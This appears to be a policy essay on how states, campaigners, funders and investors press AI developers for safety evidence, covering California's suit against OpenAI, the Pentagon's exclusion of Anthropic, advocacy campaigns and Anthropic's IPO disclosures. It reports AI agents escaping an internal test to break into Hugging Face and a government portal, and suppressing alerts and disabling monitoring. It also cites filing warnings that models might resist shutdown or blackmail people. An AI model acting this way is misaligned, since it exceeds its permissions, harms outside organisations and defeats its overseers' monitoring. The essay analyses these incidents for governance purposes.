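California sued about seven weeks after serving its subpoena. Its first claim, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, covers the allegedly misleading assurances about testing and the agents' unauthorised entry into other organisations' systems. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second claim is public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

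The complaint's caption cites these two general laws and not SB 53. Bonta may have found the older laws better suited to a breach that injured nobody. They would probably also survive the federal bill, since the June draft left general consumer protection laws in place.

Besides the injunction and penalties, the state wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties could be trivial. If a court found 80 violations and fined both named defendants $2,500 for each, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every person who received a misleading statement. But OpenAI probably has more to fear from the injunction. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that it would require the company to set up monitoring systems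 and secure its testing environments.

The suit may also produce evidence that the investigation did not. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could yield a fuller account of what happened. A judge can penalise a company that defies a discovery order, and some of the material may become public at trial. If the parties settle first, much of it may stay private. An advocate who cares most about evidence should therefore want any settlement to make that material public.

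OpenAI denies that it stonewalled the state. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents act against the company's instructions. The state answers that an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. That weakens any suggestion that the July lapse was isolated, though it doesn't contradict Pusateri's claim about severity. OpenAI's briefings can't settle whether the company withheld anything, because the complaint is about records the state has not seen.

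### Agreements without legal force

Some of what governments get from developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, the companies are expected to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work, the Associated Press reported. Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the agreement and called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

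No court can enforce the accord, because the companies entered it voluntarily and no statute makes its terms binding or sets a penalty for ignoring them. A signatory could stop using its auditor without breaking the law. If it kept telling the public that it complied, it might face legal risk, since consumer protection law can apply to false claims like those California alleges, but it could avoid that risk by no longer claiming to comply.

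State testing bodies also depend on consent. CAISI's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is voluntary, and the UK AI Security Institute has no statutory right to examine a model either. Developers have reasons to cooperate, because government specialists may find dangerous faults before release and may reassure customers. But a developer that can decline a test can also negotiate over which model the testers see, when they see it and which safeguards are switched off. The June draft would have established CAISI in statute and given it $300m over three years.

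The European Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to depend on developers' accounts, according to etailment. Under Article 92 it can demand access to a model through its API or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. For now it remains in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about how to do the testing.

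### When a government opposes a developer's restrictions

A government can use its leverage against safety measures as well as for them. Anthropic signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

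On 3 March 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic stood to lose more than its own contract, because the Pentagon could also tell other contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. The Pentagon asked some of them to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products.

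To justify excluding Anthropic, the government told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also objected to an operation the department was considering, saying it would breach Claude's terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A military that relies on a supplier's software has a legitimate interest in knowing that it will work. That interest does not settle whether the department needed to exclude Anthropic from the whole supply chain when it could have stopped buying Claude.

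Two federal courts have ruled differently on the designations. In August a court in California ruled against one and issued a permanent injunction, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the dispute was over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unconnected to its public advocacy.

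The difference lies partly in the statutes. The law before the California court concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The law before the appeals court, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority read this to include a supplier with no hostile intent, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It also held that the department's failure to follow the required procedures before the exclusion was a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the second law also required malicious intent.

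Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample on which to base a prediction.

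If the ruling stands, it could discourage developers from sending some safety signals. The government used Claude's refusals and Anthropic's statement of what its terms forbade as evidence that the company was a risk. A developer that wants military work may now set fewer limits or keep quiet about them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also notes that the government could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

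The case shows that the government had leverage over Anthropic, which lost access to a large customer while other contractors had to reconsider their use of its products. A department that cared about safety evidence could use the same buying power to demand test results. But whoever holds this power may not want developers to be more cautious. In the autumn of 2026 the same administration was both defending the designation in court and asking Anthropic to accept an outside auditor.

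### Jurisdiction, expertise and dependence

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although it covers testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers therefore dispute whether it applies to the summer's incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official told Euronews that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Even if the courts accept that reading, the Commission would gain authority over an internal test only after containment had failed.

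California's courts can easily reach OpenAI's people and records because the company is based there. But an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google, though it might warn them. A developer that neither operates nor sells in California or the EU could ignore both. The argument that governments bind all competitors is therefore strongest for companies that need the American and European markets, and it weakens when the race includes companies elsewhere.

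Officials also have to understand what they are regulating. When Pennsylvania joined the 15-state coalition, its Attorney General said in the announcement that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. The agents had escaped from an internal test. The press office may have worded this loosely, but European lawyers are arguing about that same distinction between a release and a test. The AI Office can draw on a panel of independent scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. State attorneys general have no comparable body and may have to hire experts for each case.

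Legal reporting duties also depend on what developers notice. The deadlines in SB 53 start when a developer discovers an incident, so they could not have produced a report on the Hugging Face breach while OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. Better monitoring would help, but according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A reporting law can even reward a company for looking less carefully, since the company can't report incidents it hasn't found.

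Inspection is the best remedy for this because an auditor or regulator with access to the logs can search for incidents the developer missed or left out. The federal draft would have given auditors that access every six months, and Article 92 gives the Commission a narrower right to evaluate models. The federal audits are not yet law, and as of October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic only for information.

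## The case that public campaigns can win safety commitments

People who favour public campaigns don't want to wait for an audit law or a court. They argue that a developer needs customers who trust its models, skilled people who want to work for it, and politicians willing to be seen with its chief executive. An organised group can put all of these at risk without any legal power. In the concession condition, a campaign adds to L, the loss from refusing, and raises p by showing that the group will persist. Evidence can also be fairly easy to supply, so the threat doesn't have to be very large.

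*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) offers a justification for campaigners who press private companies in the public's name. AI companies say they serve the public interest, but people disagree about what that requires, and the companies' own attempts to find out leave them in control. Anthropic, for example, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for Claude. In such exercises, the company usually picks the questions and decides which answers are feasible. Cohen and Suzor therefore want the public to be able to challenge a company's decisions from outside, which they call contestation. It depends on people being able to organise, on no single body holding all the power, and on information that doesn't come only from the company.

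A campaign's supporters are self-selected and may speak for very few people. This matters less if the campaign only makes a company justify its decisions than if it dictates them. An unrepresentative campaign can therefore defend a demand for evidence more easily than a demand to stop training, because the evidence is also useful to people who disagree with the campaigners.

### How a corporate campaign works

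Animal-welfare groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals have used corporate campaigns for years to change what food companies buy. A campaign begins with a specific demand, such as a switch to cage-free eggs by a certain year. Food companies are much more reluctant to make a promise this specific than to say they care about animals, because anyone could later show that they had broken it.

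The group then chooses a company that has a brand to protect and can afford to agree. It first asks politely, in private, and some companies agree then. If the company refuses, the group escalates through petitions, protests and bad publicity, and it can stop if the company gives in. Different groups often take on different roles. Compassion in World Farming, for instance, advises companies, while The Humane League is prepared to embarrass them.

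The company makes its commitment in public, with a deadline, so that customers and rivals know about it. The campaigners then check whether the company has kept it, and can resume the campaign if it hasn't. Otherwise, a company could end a campaign just by announcing a commitment.

A campaign using the same method might demand that a frontier developer publicly report every incident in which an agent left its test environment, within 30 days of the end of each quarter. "Be more transparent about safety" would be a poor demand because the developer could immediately claim to have met it.

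### The record on cage-free eggs

The case for copying farm animal campaigns rests on their unusually good record. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded many of them, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on farm animals in ten years. Between 2015 and 2018, nearly every big supermarket, fast-food and catering company in the United States and Europe promised to stop using eggs from caged hens. By Bollard's count, 88% of the companies whose deadline had passed, almost 1,000 of them, had kept the promise.

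Bollard's employer had a stake in the campaigns' success, so an independent count would be stronger evidence. The 88% figure also excludes companies with later deadlines, which may have postponed the harder changes. Even so, the companies changed what they bought on a scale that is hard to explain as public relations.

Campaigns in other movements have also had some success. Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and pressure probably hastened Starbucks' adoption of Fair Trade certification. But people who collect such cases are usually looking for tactics that work, and failed campaigns are less well documented.

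### How far the comparison holds for AI

An inspector can visit a farm to check whether its eggs come from caged hens. There is no comparable way to check whether an AI model is safe, or even whether its developer has tested it properly. A promise to undergo an external audit means little until someone has decided who the auditors are, which models they examine and what counts as a pass.

Animal-welfare groups faced a similar problem when they wanted companies to buy slower-growing chicken breeds but did not yet know which breeds were best. They asked companies to commit to whichever breeds a certifier, Global Animal Partnership, would approve after research at the University of Guelph. A developer could likewise promise to test each new model by methods that a named body will approve, and to publish the results. Campaigners and developers would both need to trust that body, and it would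 need to have few conflicts of interest. The federal draft of June 2026 comes close, in that it would have had CAISI certify auditors, but it is not law. Until AI has an agreed certifier, campaigners must either write the standard themselves or accept the developer's.

Cost is the other big difference. A food company that gives up caged eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can calculate the amount beforehand. A developer that delays a model might lose its lead in a market it expects to be enormous, and no realistic boycott could outweigh that loss. But competition also makes bad publicity more damaging, because a developer that loses customers or engineers loses them to a rival.

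This objection is strongest against demands to pause or delay. A campaign for evidence is more like the egg campaigns than a campaign for a moratorium is, because a developer can estimate the cost of an incident log, even with the added risk of lawsuits. But a commitment to publish evidence is still harder to enforce than a cage-free commitment, because a developer can withdraw a published policy by editing a web page, while a food company that has rebuilt its supply chain would have to pay to go back to cages.

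### Four campaigns aimed at AI developers

Campaigners have now tried several versions of the method on AI companies.

| Campaign | Demand | Tactic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Block the plan to end nonprofit control | Open letters to two attorneys general | The restructuring went ahead with 20 conditions, several of them on safety |
| AI Safety Index, since 2024 | Answer a survey and improve safety practices | Public grades | Five of nine companies answered in 2026, but four of those five had weakened pledges to pause |
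| Letter to Google DeepMind, 2025 | A timeline for publishing safety reports | Open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians | Google denied breaking its promise |
| ChatGPT boycott, 2026 | Loosen OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration | Cancelled subscriptions and a protest | New wording on domestic surveillance in a Pentagon contract |

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board later controlled the company that sold its products. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise open letters under the name Not For Private Gain, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. The attorneys general had power over the plan because they supervise charities.

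OpenAI dropped its original recapitalization plan in May 2025 and completed a different one on 28 October. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

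The agreement also gives outsiders some evidence, though mostly in private. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions. Senior executives must be available to meet staff of the attorneys general at least quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet them twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and must pay for the experts the attorneys general hire to examine it. If OpenAI breaks the terms, the attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

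The campaigners said the result was substantially better than the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The nonprofit lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), the highly capable AI that OpenAI was founded to build for everyone's benefit. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be supervising themselves. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed to caution. A document that OpenAI has not published apparently defines some of the safety committee's powers.

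Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

The campaign's contribution to this outcome is hard to measure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, two months before OpenAI announced its plan in detail. Her office's announcement credits the company's retreat to prompting by her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, and does not mention the campaigners. The campaigners may have supplied arguments and made it harder for the officials to settle for little. But Bonta and Jennings could hold up a transaction that OpenAI badly wanted,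 which no petition could have done. The case is good evidence that a campaign can help officials use power they already have, but weaker evidence that a campaign can win alone.

The agreement's record since then is mixed at best. Not For Private Gain published five indicators for judging OpenAI over the following year, much as an animal-welfare group would track a pledge. Nine months after the restructuring, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The committee's remit covers safety practices during development, so it could have required better containment. Bonta already had a right to regular meetings with OpenAI's executives, but he still had to serve a subpoena to investigate the breach.

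### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades developers about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven experts from universities and nonprofits then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks. Anthropic received the highest average grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

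A scorecard makes it easy for journalists and customers to compare companies, and it can also produce new evidence. The institute sent each company 35 questions, many about matters that developers seldom publish, such as whistleblower protection, outside testing and internal use of models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and the institute published their replies in full. This is the clearest case of a group without legal power getting developers to supply safety information on request.

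The companies that wanted a good reputation were the ones that replied. Of the four that did not, three received an F and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. xAI stopped taking part in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) had welcomed the participation of five leading companies in the previous survey as a win for transparency, but when one later withdrew, the institute could do little except lower its grade.

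The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. A company may therefore earn a high grade by describing its practices well. The institute's own views also affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute promoted, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, so outsiders can't tell how much these two mattered.

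The grades also did not stop companies from going back on earlier promises. In the 2026 edition, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with a lasting one. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, helped by a fuller safety framework, but the institute linked the industry's new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

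### The letter to Google DeepMind

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had helped test them. Fortune (2025) reported the missing card on 9 April, well before the campaign. The model was already free for anyone to use, but according to PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to frontier training, Google's head of product for Gemini had said the company considered the release "experimental".

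PauseAI's British members wrote to their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter signed by 60 parliamentarians, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) later listed 63 signatories from more than ten parties. Google had published a model card by then, so the letter asked for a timeline for future reports.

Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others checked its models. The coverage also established that Google had not given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Both can be true if the institute tested the model afterwards, but someone who read only Google's statement would probably have assumed that the tests came first. The attention the campaign attracted produced a useful fact about when the testing happened, though not an admission from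 Google.

Google's promise did not specify whether an experimental model counts as released, which is partly why Google could say it had kept the promise. The next campaign could ask for the report on the first day that anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls it.

### The ChatGPT boycott

In late January 2026, a few dozen young activists started QuitGPT, a campaign asking people to cancel ChatGPT. Their first complaint was about political donations rather than safety tests. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5m to a political group supporting President Trump. By mid-February the organisers claimed 17,000 sign-ups. If all of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription,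 OpenAI would have lost $340,000 a month. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, said that small waves of cancellations rarely sway a company but that large ones can.

The campaign grew at the end of February, after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down over surveillance and autonomous weapons and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. QuitGPT soon claimed that more than 2.5 million people had taken part, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). That figure includes people who only shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all of them had quit ChatGPT, they would have been under 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users. Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* noted that nobody could independently verify an earlier total of 700,000 pledges to cancel.

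OpenAI nevertheless changed the contract within days. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the agreement. The new wording that Mills published bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services.

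The boycott probably contributed to this, since Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Claude had meanwhile risen to first place in Apple's App Store, so OpenAI could see that its customers might switch. But Anthropic's example and criticism from many others would also have pushed OpenAI in the same direction. The street protest can hardly have mattered much. Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* puts the crowd outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March at 40 to 50 people and dates Altman's revised memo to the same day.

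QuitGPT won a promise about conduct, and outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon keeps it. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. The boycott shows that customers can make OpenAI respond quickly when a rival offers a similar product and the issue is easy to grasp. Rallying people around missing test results would be harder.

The organisers have moved further from demanding safety evidence. QuitGPT's new campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, has brought together more than 50 organisations to ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation whose backers include Brockman. The campaign makes no direct demands of developers, though its success might make disclosure laws easier to pass.

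### Opposition to data centres

Developers need data centres to train and run their models, and residents can sometimes delay one by objecting to a permit, which seems to give them strong leverage. If a delay would cost a developer $100m and objectors have a 30% chance of causing it, the expected loss is $30m, more than the $20m cost of the report in the earlier example.

It is unclear whether any group has used such opposition to obtain safety evidence. The usual objections concern electricity, water, noise and land, and QuitGPT also complains that the industry wants to build without limits to protect people and the environment. A planning board may have no authority to ask for a model's test results. Campaigners would then have to bargain directly with the developer or the company that owns the building.

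They would also struggle to get opponents to drop their objections in return for safety commitments. A resident who objects for fear of a higher electricity bill has no reason to stop when a developer publishes its incident log. A group that recruited opponents around safety from the start might avoid this problem, but it would probably be smaller.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

PauseAI wants to stop frontier training, while many other advocates would settle for audits. They disagree about whether radical groups make moderate ones look reasonable or the whole movement look extreme.

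Experiments give some support to both sides. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in which people supported a movement less after learning that it had blocked roads or vandalised property. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg studied animal rights and climate change activism and found that one group's radical tactics increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. These results are compatible, because a group that blocks a road may lose support while a more moderate group gains it by comparison.

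In the later experiments, moderate groups benefited from other groups' radical tactics, not their radical aims. Among groups campaigning on AI, those with the most radical aims have mostly used mild tactics. PauseAI's letter to Google, for example, asked the company to keep a promise and was signed by a former defence secretary. If the same holds for AI, a demand to halt training may do little to help moderate groups as long as the people making it behave politely. Not For Private Gain asked for everything and got part of it, but it was addressed to officials who could block the deal, so its result is little evidence of how the public reacts.

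Some opponents of regulation may also think extremism discredits a movement. QuitGPT alleges that Leading the Future ran a fake activist account that called for political violence. If the allegation is true, whoever ran the account expected such calls to hurt the real activists.

Public support in a survey doesn't mean a developer will make a concession. A radical group can start a conflict with a developer and a moderate group can then offer a way to settle it, which is how animal-welfare groups often divide the work. But the moderates can't guarantee that a settlement would end the radicals' campaign. Evaluators have more to lose than most groups from being associated with a radical campaign, because they may need a developer's permission to read its transcripts, and the developer may shut them out over a protest they had nothing to do with.

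## The case that funders, suppliers and customers can set terms

An investor, a cloud company or a large customer can withhold its own money or services from a developer, whereas a campaign group has to persuade other people to stop paying the developer or working for it. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars and many scarce chips, and the model earns nothing without customers. Any of these investors, suppliers or customers could write a demand for evidence of safety into a contract, with a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

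Contracts also avoid some of the problems of laws and campaigns. A developer can show test results to a customer in confidence, which protects its trade secrets. A lender in London can impose terms on a company in California without waiting for a treaty. And if a contract comes up for renewal every year, the developer has to satisfy the other side each year.

Funders, suppliers and customers can set terms only if the developer can't easily replace them and they want evidence of safety enough to risk losing the deal. They differ a lot on both counts.

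### Donors and early investors

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30m over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit with nothing to sell. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and the foundation said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money itself. On paper, this was about as strong a position as a donor could get, because a director can question the chief executive and vote on who runs the organisation.

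Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. By 2023 Microsoft had reportedly committed about $13bn to OpenAI, far more than any donor had given.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do this and no duty to maximise profits. Altman returned five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Toner was one of the directors who left.

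OpenAI's directors had the power to remove Altman but couldn't keep him out. Microsoft had offered to hire him and any staff who followed, so he had a good alternative to returning. If the board had refused to take him back, it would have been left with a company without its main investor's support or most of its employees.

What the crisis shows about safety is less clear. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety. But Toner said the same year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the strongest right a donor had obtained did not secure even advance notice of OpenAI's best-known product. A donor who wants evidence would do better to specify which documents it wants and when.

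Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that investors and customers frantically wanted to know afterwards whether the same thing could happen at the company. They were worried about whether the business would survive, which is a different question from whether its models were safe.

A $30m grant like the one in 2017 would now buy very little influence. Anthropic raised more than 3,500 times as much, $107.3bn, around its stock market listing in November 2026. It has also agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1bn a month for computing power, so $30m would cover roughly seven hours. Donors can still influence people who later hold office at a developer. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* noted that at least two of Anthropic's early trustees had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement also linked to some of the directors who dismissed Altman.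 Donors also fund some of the evaluators and campaigners who press developers from outside.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

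US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose its accounts, who controls it and the material risks it faces. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted one that it needed to include. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

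Anthropic could in theory owe buyers the whole $81.3bn that the offering raised, far more than any fine in the state laws on frontier AI. But when the law calculates damages, it ignores anything a buyer paid above the offer price. The shares were trading above that price, at around $99, later on the first day, so even someone who had paid $111.50 that morning had no loss to claim.

Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a registration statement before the shares are sold. A deal lawyer compared Anthropic's seven drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic removed a boast about record-breaking adoption by businesses and replaced a forward-looking sales figure with one based on past results. The lawyer inferred that the SEC's staff had asked for these edits, though their letters were not yet public. Few outsiders can challenge a developer's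 claims line by line like this, but the edits the lawyer described concerned sales and control, not safety tests.

Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that models might resist being shut down, blackmail people or gain access to other organisations' systems. It also warned that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The State of AI, a trade site, argues that such warnings used to carry little risk for Anthropic and even helped its brand, but that it can be held legally liable for what it says in a prospectus.

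A company selling shares can be sued for leaving a risk out of its filing but faces little legal danger for listing too many, so a careless developer's lawyers would produce much the same list as a careful one's. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

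The financial figures are more informative, because auditors and investors can check them. On 30 September Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments. It had committed to about $895.4bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, but only $69.8bn of that was due within 12 months. It could have paid that almost twice over before selling any shares to the public. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141bn and still had most of it.

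Investors therefore had little to threaten Anthropic with in the short run, and they have now paid. Later funders may have more bargaining power, since the company can't meet commitments of $895.4bn from its current cash. Dario Amodei told CNBC that he would like to borrow at some point, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Lenders often require regular reports and can demand early repayment if a borrower breaks the terms. They could also require reports of safety incidents, unless Anthropic could borrow as cheaply from a lender that didn't.

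Now that it is listed, Anthropic must also publish quarterly and annual reports, and it can face fraud claims over what it tells the market, including about safety. In 2022, for example, Boeing paid the SEC $200m to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft after two fatal crashes.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If internal records later showed the company had knowingly rushed a release, shareholders who lost money could cite that promise in a lawsuit against it. A court might still find the promise too vague for an investor to rely on.

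The reporting rules don't fit AI incidents very well. Since 2023, a listed company has had to report a cyberattack on its systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. The rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and data, so a company whose agents caused a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not have to report it.

### What new shareholders can vote on

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out.

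| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it |
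| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |

The founders' special share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it, and if they can't agree, it generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. The arrangement begins to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculated that each founder also holds ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the vote, which brings the founders' combined total to about 61%.

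Anthropic added the founders' share after the first draft of the registration statement, and investors still paid $5 more than the top of the original price range. They were evidently willing to buy without the power to set terms.

The trust is supposed to protect the company's mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its trustees have no financial stake. Its original design gave them advance notice of some major decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). That makes the trustees better placed to ask for evidence than any public shareholder, though the reported terms don't require them to share it. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, and Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule them.

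Shareholders can also put proposals to a company's annual meeting. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2023, about 21% backed a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation. All three proposals failed, and none would have been binding. But directors may well decide to publish something in response when 43% of the votes go against management.

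At Anthropic, the same 37.5% support among Class A votes would come to under 19% of the total if the founders voted against the proposal. SEC thresholds set in 2020 also require a shareholder to have held at least $25,000 of stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, before making a proposal. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock at its listing would have to wait until November 2027.

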